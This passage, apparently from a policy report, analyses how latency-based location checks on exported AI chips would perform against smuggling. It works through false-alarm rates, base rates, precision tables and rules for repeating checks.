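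The record of each chip's intended location can also be out of date. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's records show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today. If an owner moved a server from Johor to Tokyo with permission but nobody updated the record, its chips would fail a check against the Johor address. Partly for this reason, CSET wants one organization to keep track of each chip's intended location, even after a resale.

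Satellite positioning would avoid network delays, and under good conditions it is accurate to within a few meters. But the signals often can't get through a data center's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. They can also be faked for as little as $200, according to IAPS.

### Where to set the limit

An operator has to choose the slowest reply that will pass. A strict limit fails many lawful chips with poor connections, while a generous one passes some chips in China. The table shows this trade-off for a landmark in Osaka. The percentages are assumed, but the times are realistic, since the average round trip in the IAPS example is about 9 milliseconds from Tokyo and 48 from Shanghai.

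| Slowest reply that passes (round trip) | Maximum distance | False-alarm rate, chips in Japan | Sensitivity, chips in Shanghai | Sensitivity divided by false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 15% | 100% | 7 |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 6% | 97% | 16 |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 2% | 90% | 45 |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 0.5% | 45% | 90 |

Sensitivity is 100% in the first row because Shanghai is about 1,370 kilometers from Osaka, and light in fiber takes nearly 14 milliseconds to make the round trip. If the limit is higher than that, the operator relies on the connection from Shanghai being slower than this minimum. It usually is, but with a limit of 50 milliseconds, an average reply from Shanghai passes.

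The last column is the factor by which an alert raises the odds that a chip was diverted. It is highest in the bottom row, so an operator who cared only about precision would choose that limit. Investigators would rarely waste time on false alerts, but the check would miss more than half of the diverted chips.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, the later proposal, would derive the limit from data. Landmarks at known positions would ping each other, so each ping would match a delay with a true distance. The operator would then draw a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, placed so that about 95% of the measurements fall below it. In the other 5%, the connection was so fast that the landmarks are farther apart than the curve allows.

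What that 5% means for a chip depends on the question the operator asks. If the operator asks whether the chip could be in China, a diverted chip with an unusually direct connection, like the one in Guangzhou described earlier, would pass, and the 5% would be missed diversions. Slow replies from lawful chips would still cause false alarms, but their rate can't be worked out from the 95% figure.

If the operator instead asks whether the chip could be at its licensed site, a lawful chip with a very fast connection to a distant landmark would fail, because it would seem closer to that landmark than its site is. The 5% would then be false alarms, a rate 2.5 times the highest assumed for the fleet and 5,000 times the lowest.

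More landmarks can make this worse. If each circle independently had a 5% chance of excluding the true site, the chance that at least one did so would be

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

for $k$ landmarks, which is 14% for three and 40% for ten. An operator therefore can't require all the circles to agree. The method that the proposal favors tolerates a few wrong landmarks, but an operator who ignores a few circles may also ignore the only one that would have exposed a diverted chip.

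The operator could draw the curve at 99.9% instead of 95%. The circles would then very rarely exclude the true location, but they would be larger, and more of them would include China.

Published accuracy figures do not show how large these errors would be. The proposal cites research with a median error below 100 kilometers, including a European study with 80 landmarks. Half of the estimates were worse than the median, by an unspecified amount. The false-alarm rate depends on the worst few percent of estimates or, under the most demanding assumption, the worst one in 100,000. The proposal says that accuracy in the permitted countries still "requires empirical validation".

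### How many clean results it takes

Suppose somebody tests a check on lawful chips and gets no false alarms at all. If the true false-alarm rate is $f$ and the $n$ trials are independent, the chance of that result is

$$(1-f)^n$$

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for $f$. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\ln(1-f)$ is close to $-f$ when $f$ is small,

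$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So $n$ clean trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the size of the test needed for each of the assumed rates:

| False-alarm rate to demonstrate | Independent trials needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 150 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

One false alarm would raise the last requirement to about 474,000 trials.

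None of the three tests comes close. Even if Server Location Verification had accepted all 83 true claims, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would have been 3.6%. It actually made two errors in 83, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 8.4%. A check with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make no errors in 83 trials 92% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.001% would do so 99.9% of the time, so 83 trials are too few to distinguish them.

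Perfect scores in related work need the same caution. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, identify individual GPUs by small differences in their hardware rather than by a secret key, and report up to 100% accuracy in "small-scale tests". Alpay and Alpay also got a perfect score with fingerprints, on 358 timing profiles. That would put the error rate below 0.8% if the profiles were independent trials, but they all came from two GPUs of different models, one profile per processing unit. They are therefore weak evidence that the method could tell apart thousands of chips of the same model.

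Lack of independence is also a problem when testing a fleet. Nvidia could collect 300,000 results by checking 100,000 chips three times each. But chips in the same building share a router and a route to the landmark, so if the route is slow, they probably all fail together. If the 100,000 chips were in 100 data centers, also an assumed number, the test might be only slightly more informative than 100 independent trials. If no checks failed, the test would then show that the failure rate is below 3%, whereas 300,000 independent results would show that it is below 0.001%.

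A rate of 0.001% may still be attainable. A data center near a landmark, for example, might never send a reply too slow to pass the check. But a pilot with a few hundred machines can't establish such a rate, and a company that announced it after one would be guessing.

Testing sensitivity takes fewer trials, but the chips it requires are harder to find. To show that a check misses fewer than 10% of diverted chips, an operator would need about 30 independent tests on chips in forbidden places, with no misses. The H200s that Nvidia has legally sold to Chinese customers could stand in for smuggled chips if their owners agreed, but these tests would not reproduce a smuggler's behavior.

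### Diverted chips that a check cannot see

The tests measured how often a method was wrong about machines that were switched on, connected and set up to reply. A diverted chip may meet none of these conditions. It can fail a timed check only if the tracking program covers it, it is switched on, and its messages reach a landmark server.

Coverage depends partly on the law. The passage Rehman quotes from the Chip Security Act covers chips that are "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred", which apparently excludes a chip that was already abroad and stayed with its owner. Even a covered chip might not have its replies timed, because the Act allows other methods, including company attestations, according to Newsroom America. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, expects "air-gapped" data centers, which have no connection to outside networks, to be checked by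 on-site audits. Nvidia's own requirement will cover only neoclouds outside the United States.

Deliberate evasion would lower sensitivity further, by an amount that none of the published tests measured.

The separate losses multiply. Let $c$ be the share of diverted chips that the program covers, $a$ the share of those that are powered and connected, and $s_0$ the chance that a diverted chip fails the check when it does answer. The effective sensitivity is

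$$s_{\text{eff}} = c \times a \times s_0$$

If the program covers 80% of diverted chips, 70% of those answer, and the check catches 95% of the ones that answer, it would detect 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.95, or 53%, of diverted chips. A perfect timing method would raise that only to 56%, while covering every chip would raise it to 67%. An agency with these numbers would gain more from enrolling more chips than from buying better landmarks.

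The 90% detection rate assumed for the fleet of 5 million doesn't account for diverted chips outside the checks' coverage, because the tracked fleet contains only covered chips. It does account for covered chips that don't answer. To reach 90%, a check that catches 95% of the diverted chips that answer would need about 95% of the diverted chips in the fleet to answer. That is optimistic, because their owners have a strong incentive to disconnect them. Flagging prolonged silence would catch some of the disconnected chips but would also produce more false alarms.

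Chips in transit are a particular problem for a new program. If a smuggled chip spends 30 days in transit before somebody installs it (an assumed figure), then at Epoch AI's estimated pace of 767 diverted chips a day, about 23,000 would be in transit at any time once the flow was steady. After 326 days, when smugglers had diverted 5% of the fleet, those chips would be 9% of all diverted chips. After 65 days, when smugglers had diverted 1% of the fleet, they would be 46%, so the check could catch at most 54% of diverted chips, however accurate its timing. After a week, with 0.1% of the fleet diverted, every diverted chip would still be in transit, and only lawful chips could fail a timed check.

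## Alerts from one check of the whole fleet

One check of all 5 million chips would produce between about 4,500 and 320,000 alerts, depending on which of the assumed rates are right. Between 4% and almost 100% of those alerts would be true.

Let $N$ be the number of chips in the fleet and, as before, $p$ the diversion rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The fleet contains $Np$ diverted chips, and the check raises an alert for a share $s$ of them. The other $N(1-p)$ chips are lawful, and the check raises an alert for a share $f$ of those. On average, one round therefore gives

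$$\text{true alerts} = N\,p\,s \qquad\qquad \text{false alerts} = N\,(1-p)\,f$$

Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the same formula for precision as before, because $N$ cancels out:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{N\,p\,s}{N\,p\,s + N\,(1-p)\,f} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

The odds that an alert is true don't depend on $N$ either, and are still $\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{s}{f}$.

If smugglers have diverted 1% of the fleet and the false-alarm rate is 2%, one check produces 45,000 true alerts (5,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.9) and 99,000 false ones (5,000,000 × 0.99 × 0.02). Precision is 31%, the same as for the invented fleet of 1,000 chips, because every count is 5,000 times as large.

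These are averages. If every chip passed or failed independently, the number of false alerts would almost always be within 1,000 of 99,000. Chips in the same data center tend to fail together, so the number would vary much more in practice, but the average would be the same.

### Nine combinations

The table combines the three assumed diversion rates with the three assumed false-alarm rates. Sensitivity is 90% throughout, also by assumption.

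| Diversion rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | False alerts per true alert | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 4,500 | 99,900 | 22 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4,500 | 4,995 | 1.1 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 4,500 | 50 | 0.01 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 2% | 45,000 | 99,000 | 2.2 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 45,000 | 4,950 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 45,000 | 50 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 5% | 2% | 225,000 | 95,000 | 0.42 | 70% |
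| 5% | 0.1% | 225,000 | 4,750 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 5% | 0.001% | 225,000 | 48 | 0.0002 | 99.98% |

The number of false alerts hardly depends on how much smuggling there is, because most of the fleet is lawful in every row. An operator could estimate the number to within about 5% by multiplying the false-alarm rate by all 5 million chips, which gives 100,000, 5,000 or 50 false alerts, depending on the rate.

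*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, calls the number in the table's column of false alerts per true alert the false positive index. The Council considered an agency with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, the same 0.1% as in the top rows of the table. A polygraph more accurate than any in real use, set to catch 80% of the spies, would wrongly flag about 200 employees for each spy it caught. If the same polygraph, at the same setting, were used on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 83% of those who failed would be guilty.

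The Council concluded that the base rate was "by far the most important" influence on the index, ahead of the test's accuracy and the threshold for failing it. For the chip fleet, the false-alarm rate matters more. Lowering the diversion rate from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the number of false alerts per true alert by 53, while raising the false-alarm rate from 0.001% to 2% multiplies it by 2,000. The Council compared polygraphs within a fairly narrow range of accuracy, but nobody has narrowed the range of possible false-alarm rates for location checks that far.

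Precision doesn't account for the diverted chips that pass the check. At a diversion rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, 5,000 diverted chips would pass, along with about 4.85 million lawful ones. A pass is still reassuring about any single chip, because only about one passing chip in 1,000 would be diverted, compared with one chip in 100 before the check.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

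An alert is as likely to be true as false when the two counts are equal. Setting $N\,p\,s$ equal to $N\,(1-p)\,f$ and solving for $f$ gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

$$f_{\text{even}} = \frac{s\,p}{1-p}$$

As a rule of thumb, most alerts are false if the share of lawful chips that fail the check is larger than the share of the fleet that smugglers have diverted. When diversion is rare, the exact threshold is slightly lower than the diversion rate.

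To reach a higher precision $P$, the operator needs a false-alarm rate of at most $(1-P)/P$ times the break-even rate. That is 1/9 of the break-even rate for a precision of 90% and 1/99 for a precision of 99%. The table shows the highest false-alarm rate that would give each precision.

| Diversion rate | For 50% precision | For 90% precision | For 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.0009% |
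| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Researchers measured a false-alert rate of roughly 2% on websites and ordinary computers. At that rate, most alerts would be true if smugglers had diverted 5% of the fleet, but not if they had diverted 1%. By the rule of three, showing that a check's false-alert rate is below break-even takes about 60 independent trials without a false alert at a diversion rate of 5%, about 330 at 1% and about 3,300 at 0.1%.

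The same equation gives the number of diverted chips above which most alerts would be true. That number is about 109,000 with a false-alarm rate of 2%, about 5,500 with a rate of 0.1%, and 56 with a rate of 0.001%.

Alerts can be useful even when more than 50% of them are false. In the worst row of the table of nine combinations, 22 out of every 23 alerts are false. But an investigator who picked chips at random would have to check 1,000 on average to find a diverted one, so even these alerts cut the search by a factor of 43. Whether they are worth following up depends on what an investigation costs.

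An alert with a precision of 4% or 31% needs follow-up before it counts as verification, which Avellar and Grunewald define as obtaining information that determines "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has violated export controls. The operator faces the problem that *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes for computer networks, where acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

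### Larger and smaller fleets

Fleet size doesn't affect precision as long as the diversion rate stays the same. If the number of diverted chips stays the same instead, every chip added to the fleet is lawful and can only produce false alerts. With $D$ for the number of diverted chips,

$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{D\,s}{(N-D)\,f}$$

so doubling the fleet roughly halves the odds that an alert is true. The table assumes a false-alarm rate of 2%.

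| Fleet | True and false alerts, 1% diverted | Precision | True and false alerts, 50,000 chips diverted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9,000 and 19,800 | 31% | 45,000 and 19,000 | 70% |
| 5 million | 45,000 and 99,000 | 31% | 45,000 and 99,000 | 31% |
| 10 million | 90,000 and 198,000 | 31% | 45,000 and 199,000 | 18% |
| 20 million | 180,000 and 396,000 | 31% | 45,000 and 399,000 | 10% |

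The truth is probably somewhere between the two cases. Smuggling depends on how many chips Chinese buyers want and how many smugglers can move, and building another data center in Norway, for example, affects neither. But a larger fleet gives smugglers more resellers to buy from. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025. Assuming smuggling keeps growing at that pace and the fleet doubles every year, the ratio of newly diverted chips to the fleet would fall by about a sixth each year.

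Lawmakers therefore have reason to consider which customers a tracking law should cover. Suppose that risky customers hold a fifth of the fleet, or 1 million chips, including 40,000 of the 50,000 diverted chips (both figures are assumed). Checking only those customers would give 36,000 true and 19,200 false alerts, a precision of 65%. Checking the other 4 million chips would add 9,000 true and 79,800 false alerts, a precision of 10%. Leaving those chips out would avoid about four-fifths of the false alerts and miss a fifth of the true ones, though it could miss more once smugglers noticed which customers were not being checked.

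### Better sensitivity or fewer false alarms

If 1% of chips are diverted and the check falsely flags 2% of the rest, catching every diverted chip would raise the share of alerts that are true only from 31% to 34%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would halve the false alerts and raise that share to 48%.

The odds depend on $s/f$, so doubling sensitivity would raise them as much as halving the false-alarm rate. But a sensitivity of 90% can rise by only a ninth, to 100%, while the false-alarm rate can fall by a factor of 10 or 1,000.

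For the same reason, precision can look acceptable even when a check misses many diversions. In the earlier example, incomplete coverage and disconnected chips reduced effective sensitivity to 53%. If the same happened in this fleet, precision would fall only from 31% to 21%, but missed diversions would rise from 5,000 to 23,500.

An operator often has to trade sensitivity for specificity. The earlier example of a landmark in Osaka illustrated how both change with the longest reply time that passes. The next table applies the rates assumed in that example to the whole fleet, with 1% of chips diverted.

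| Slowest reply that passes | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | False alerts avoided per true alert lost, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 50,000 | 742,500 | 6% | – |
| 20 ms | 48,500 | 297,000 | 14% | 297 |
| 30 ms | 45,000 | 99,000 | 31% | 57 |
| 50 ms | 22,500 | 24,750 | 48% | 3.3 |

Going from 10 to 20 milliseconds avoids 297 false alerts for every true alert it loses, so it is an easy choice. The last step also raises precision, but it loses half of the true alerts and avoids only about three false alerts for each one lost.

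All these calculations treat sensitivity and the false-alarm rate as fixed while the diversion rate varies. Medical statisticians usually treat tests for disease the same way, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends this for practical purposes. But *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* points out that this assumes only the disease affects the test result.

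If location checks deterred the clumsy smugglers, those who remained would be better at evading the checks, so sensitivity would probably fall along with the diversion rate. With 0.1% of the fleet diverted and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, precision is 47% at a sensitivity of 90% but only 23% at a sensitivity of 30%.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

In a well-known 2000 paper on false alarms in computer security, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson calculated how accurate software for detecting break-ins would have to be, given that break-ins are rare. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while forgetting how rare the event is.

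Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers that together log 1 million records a day. Attackers make two attempts a day, and each leaves traces in 10 records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.002%. A detector that caught every attack and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If it caught 70% of attacks, which Axelsson thought more realistic, precision would be 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even with perfect detection, because there would be about 1,000 false alarms a day and only 20 true ones.

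He concluded that a detector is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, rather than how well it recognizes attacks. He compared published tests with his standard, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and found that the best detectors came close but several had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

If Axelsson's base rate applied to the chip fleet, 100 of the 5 million chips would be diverted. A check with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise 90 true alerts and 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be true. With the lowest false-alarm rate assumed, 0.001%, 64% would be true. But at the pace Epoch AI estimates for 2025, smugglers would divert 100 chips in about three hours. The lowest diversion rate assumed for the fleet is 50 times Axelsson's base rate, and Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, 5.6% of the fleet, is 2,800 times that base rate.

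Axelsson's standard is therefore much stricter than a location check needs. If 1% of the fleet were diverted, 90% of alerts would be true even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a hundred times higher than his standard allows. The base rate in his paper doesn't apply to exported chips, so the paper doesn't support the claim that nearly all alerts about them must be false.

The two base rates also measure somewhat different things. Axelsson admitted that his probabilities were assumptions and that he had counted 10 records as one event without much justification. If his computers had logged ten times as many harmless records, the base rate would have fallen to a tenth of its value, even with the same two attacks a day. A chip is a more natural unit to count, and a diverted chip stays diverted, whereas an attack may last only a minute.

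His point about sensitivity does carry over, as does his worry about the people who receive the alarms. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. By that standard, most operators would already have stopped trusting a location check at break-even.

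A large fleet also produces many more alerts than Axelsson's site, which had about three a day at his standard. With 5% of the fleet diverted and a false-alarm rate of 2%, precision would be 70%, slightly better than the 66% Axelsson calculated. But one check of the whole fleet would produce 95,000 false alerts.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, showed how a large volume of data can produce more false alarms than people can review. His example is a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets of data an hour. If 0.37% of the packets trigger false alarms, there are 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

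### What a quoted false-alarm rate might mean

Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several quantities. The table applies five of the definitions he collected to a single round, with 1% of the fleet diverted, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% in the sense used here.

| Definition of "false alarm rate" | Result |
|---|---|
| False alerts as a share of lawful chips (the meaning used here) | 2% |
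| False alerts as a share of all alerts | 69% |
| Missed diversions as a share of diverted chips | 10% |
| Average of the 2% and the 10% | 6% |
| Sum of the 2% and the 10% | 12% |

Erbacher rejects the last three because a missed attack raises no alarm, but he found them in published papers. Axelsson defines the term in the first sense but also writes of a 50% false alarm rate when he means that half of all alarms are false. If a company announced a 2% false alarm rate for its location check without giving a formula, the figure would be hard to use, because it would mean a precision of 98% in the second sense but could mean a precision of 4% in the first.

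Precision measured in a trial can also mislead, because trials usually include a far larger share of positive cases than real use does. In one data set that Erbacher mentions, 40% of the examples were attacks. If a trial of 1,000 chips included 400 in forbidden places, the assumed check would raise 360 true and 12 false alerts, a precision of 97%. In a fleet with 0.1% of chips diverted, the same check would have a precision of 4%.

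Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found the base-rate fallacy in about a tenth of them. They recommend reporting precision together with sensitivity, but warn that precision misleads when the test data contain too many positive cases. A company testing location checks would do better to publish the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately, with the number of trials used to measure each. Readers could then calculate the precision for any diversion rate they considered likely.

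### From smuggling estimates to a range of precision

The published smuggling estimates come with intervals. If nothing else changes, precision rises with the number of diverted chips, so the low and high ends of each estimate give the low and high ends of an interval for precision.

The table assumes that all the smuggled chips in each estimate belonged to the fleet of 5 million and that nobody had recovered any. The brackets show 90% intervals, except in the last row, where they show the range Grunewald gave with his forecast. His forecast was in B300-equivalents, which the table counts as chips.

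| Estimate | Diverted chips | Share of the fleet | Precision, 2% false-alarm rate | Precision, 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 9.3% (4.2%–22%) | 82% (66%–93%) | 98.9% (97.5%–99.6%) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 only | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 5.6% (2.2%–15%) | 73% (50%–89%) | 98% (95%–99.4%) |
| CNAS, 2024 only | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 2.7% (0.3%–15%) | 56% (13%–89%) | 96% (75%–99.4%) |
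| Grunewald's forecast for 2026 | 20,000 (2,000–100,000) | 0.4% (0.04%–2%) | 15% (2%–48%) | 78% (26%–95%) |

On Epoch AI's numbers, even a check with a 2% false-alarm rate would raise mostly true alerts. At the top of the cumulative interval, 22% of the fleet would be diverted and 93% of alerts would be true. Axelsson noted that if attacks reached 30% of activity, false alarms would no longer be the main concern, because the attacks themselves would be a serious problem for the site.

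The precision in the first row is probably too high, because most chips smuggled before tracking began would never enter the fleet. A new fleet in a year like the one Grunewald forecast for 2026 would be closer to the last row, where most alerts are false at a 2% false-alarm rate across the whole range.

Across the four rows, precision ranges from 2% to 93% with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and from 26% to 99.6% with a rate of 0.1%. With a rate of 0.001%, it is at least 97% in every row. So a low false-alarm rate also makes precision much easier to predict when the amount of smuggling is unknown.

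A low rate would also help to measure the smuggling. If one round produces $A$ alerts in total, the equations for true and false alerts give

$$p = \frac{A/N - f}{s - f}$$

With 144,000 alerts, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, this gives a diversion rate of 1%, or 50,000 chips. But if the false-alarm rate were actually 2.5%, the same 144,000 alerts would imply only about 22,000 diverted chips, and at 2.9% there might be none. A check with a false-alarm rate near 0.1% would be far more informative. It would raise about 50,000 alerts if 1% of the fleet were diverted, and even if the actual false-alarm rate were twice what the operator believed, the estimate would be off by only about 5,500 chips.

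## What changes when the checks are repeated

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, each round of checks on 5 million chips produces about 5,000 new false alerts. True alerts don't accumulate the same way, because investigators need to find each diverted chip only once. Precision therefore falls after the first round, even though the check is as accurate as before.

Nobody has settled how often the checks would run. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS request them "periodically" but don't name an interval.

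The table shows the first five days of a program of daily checks. It assumes that smugglers have already diverted 1% of the fleet and then take another 767 chips a day, Epoch AI's estimated pace for 2025. Sensitivity is 90%. The table also assumes, optimistically, that investigators remove every flagged diverted chip before the next round.

| Daily round | Diverted chips in the fleet | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
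|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 2 | 5,767 | 5,190 | 5,000 | 51% |
| 3 | 1,344 | 1,210 | 5,000 | 19% |
| 4 | 901 | 811 | 5,000 | 14% |
| 5 | 857 | 771 | 5,000 | 13% |

From then on, the checks produce about 767 true alerts a day, equal to the number of new diversions. About 690 are for chips diverted since the previous round, and the rest are for chips that earlier rounds missed. The first day's 90% precision reflects a backlog of diverted chips that the program clears almost immediately.

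### Daily, weekly or monthly rounds

More newly diverted chips build up when rounds are further apart, but the number of false alerts per round stays the same. The next table counts only chips diverted since the previous round. It uses Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 chips diverted in 2025 and Grunewald's forecast of 20,000 for 2026.

| Interval | False alerts per year | New true alerts per round, 280,000 a year | Precision | New true alerts per round, 20,000 a year | Precision |
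|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1.8 million | 690 | 12% | 49 | 1% |
| Weekly | 260,000 | 4,850 | 49% | 350 | 6% |
| Monthly | 60,000 | 21,000 | 81% | 1,500 | 23% |

The price of waiting is later discovery. If $T$ is the time between rounds, a newly diverted chip waits $T/2$ on average for its first check. A check misses it with probability $1-s$, and each miss costs another $T$. The average delay before discovery is

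$$T\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With a sensitivity of 90%, the checks would take an average of about 15 hours to detect a diverted chip if rounds were daily, 4.3 days if weekly and 19 days if monthly. At 767 diversions a day, about 470 diverted chips would be undetected at any time with daily rounds, 3,300 with weekly rounds and 14,300 with monthly rounds.

Switching from monthly to daily rounds would add nearly 1.8 million false alerts a year and find each diverted chip about 18 days sooner. If 280,000 chips are diverted a year, each extra false alert corresponds to finding one chip about three days earlier. At 20,000 diversions a year, the gain is about five hours. Daily alerts from a single check are hard to justify at that rate, especially since a smuggled chip may already have spent weeks in transit, where a timing check can't find it.

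Repeating the checks gives the operator another chance to catch a diverted chip it missed. If each check has an independent 10% chance of missing a diverted chip, only 1% of diverted chips pass two checks and 0.1% pass three. The sensitivity of each check therefore matters less when checks are repeated than in a single round.

But repeating the checks would not catch every diverted chip. Alpay and Alpay note that their method can accept a false location close to the true one, which they attribute to their landmarks only being able to narrow the location to a broad region. Checking again from the same landmarks would probably give the same answer. In their test, they resolved the one ambiguous location by using the network's addresses and ownership, and more timing measurements might not have resolved it. If the same 10% of diverted chips passed every time, 28,000 of the 280,000 chips diverted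 in a year would never raise an alert.

### First alerts and repeat alerts

An alert about a chip that has failed a check before is less informative than an alert about one that hasn't. An operator who counts both kinds of alert together can't tell how many chips are under suspicion.

If errors are independent from one check to the next, the chance that a lawful chip raises at least one false alert in $n$ checks is

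$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With daily checks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a lawful chip's chance of failing at least once in a year is $1-0.999^{365}$, or 31%. About 1.5 million lawful chips would fail at least once. The year's false alerts would total about 1.8 million, of which about 300,000 would be repeat alerts on the same chips.

| False-alarm rate | Lawful chips with an alert in a year, daily checks | Weekly checks | Monthly checks |
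|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.9% | 65% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

If each check had a 2% chance of wrongly flagging a lawful chip, almost every lawful chip would be flagged at least once in a year of daily checks. An investigator would then learn almost nothing from the fact that a chip had failed once.

Counting repeat alerts on the same chip can also make a program look far more precise than it is. Suppose nobody acts on the alerts, the number of diverted chips stays at 50,000, and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. Over a year, the diverted chips raise about 16.4 million alerts and lawful chips raise 1.8 million, so precision per alert is still 90%. But the alerts come from 50,000 diverted chips and about 1.5 million lawful ones, so only 3% of the chips that raised an alert are diverted.

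Diverted and lawful chips are easy to tell apart by how many checks they fail. An average diverted chip fails 328 of its 365 checks, while an average lawful chip fails about once every three years. An operator can use this difference to distinguish them by waiting for a second or third failure.

### Requiring several failures

The later IAPS proposal recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if they show a consistent pattern. It also recommends checking a chip again when a measured delay is unusually long, instead of raising an alert at once.

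Suppose each daily round consists of three attempts, and a chip raises an alert only if it fails all three. If the attempts are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of 2%, the combined rate is $0.02^3$, or 0.0008%. False alerts fall from 36.5 million a year to about 14,600. Sensitivity also falls, from 90% to $0.9^3$, or 73%, because a diverted chip escapes detection that day if it passes any of the three attempts.

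That loss has a limited effect because the chip goes through another round the next day. By the formula above, the average delay before discovery rises by six hours, from 15 to 21, which is well worth accepting to avoid more than 36 million false alerts.

Flagging a chip only if it fails every attempt is not the best rule, at least when the attempts are independent. The table compares rules that can flag a chip even if it passes some attempts, again assuming that each attempt has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%.

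| Failures required in each daily round | Combined false-alarm rate | Combined sensitivity | False alerts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 90% | 36.5 million |
| 2 of 2 | 0.04% | 81% | 730,000 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0008% | 73% | 14,600 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 97% | 2.2 million |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 99% | 142,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 92% | 1,400 |

Flagging a chip only if it fails at least four of five attempts catches more diverted chips than a single attempt and produces about 25,000 times fewer false alerts. Allowing some passes helps more if smugglers can sometimes make a chip look closer than it is. If a diverted chip failed only half its attempts, requiring three failures out of three would catch 12.5% of diverted chips per round, while requiring at least three out of five would catch 50%.

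A single pass should clear a chip only if the limit on reply times is so strict that no signal from China could meet it. A pass then proves that the chip was elsewhere at that moment, unless a landmark or key has been compromised. In the Osaka example, a limit of 10 milliseconds caught every chip in Shanghai but failed 15% of lawful chips in Japan. If those failures were independent, requiring five in a row before raising an alert would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.008% and still catch every diverted chip.

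The results of repeated checks on the same chip almost certainly aren't independent. A lawful chip that misses a 10-millisecond limit today probably has a long route to the landmark, and will have the same route tomorrow.

### Errors that last

If 0.1% of lawful chips had a lasting routing fault that made them fail every check, each round would flag 5,000 of them, the same number that a random false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag. After one round, the operator couldn't tell the two cases apart. After a year of daily checks, random errors would have flagged about 1.5 million lawful chips at least once, while the routing fault would have flagged the same 5,000 every day.

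Let $q$ be the share of lawful chips with a lasting fault and $r$ the false-alarm rate among the rest. If an alert requires $k$ failures out of $k$, the combined false-alarm rate is

$$q + (1-q)\,r^k$$

The second term shrinks quickly as $k$ grows, but $q$ stays the same. If the overall 2% consists of 0.1% with lasting faults and 1.9% random failures, requiring three failures would leave about 5,034 false alerts in the first round. If all the errors were random, it would leave 40. No confirmation rule could bring the false-alarm rate down to 0.001% unless fewer than one lawful chip in 100,000 had a lasting fault.

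The best evidence for such a floor comes from the 2013 test of Client Presence Verification. *Internet Location Verification* (Abdou, 2015) reports that, away from the triangles' edges, the false-alarm rate fell from 4.1% after 10 measurements, which took a minute, to 2.0% after 100. It was no lower after 600, which took an hour. Three of the computers had exceptionally long delays throughout, for reasons Abdou could not identify.

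About a third of the 146 true claims were far enough from an edge to count, so the 2.0% is probably one claim out of 49. That is enough to show that lasting errors happen, but too little to estimate how common they are. An hour is also a short time, and some of those delays might have gone away by the next day, while new ones might have appeared.

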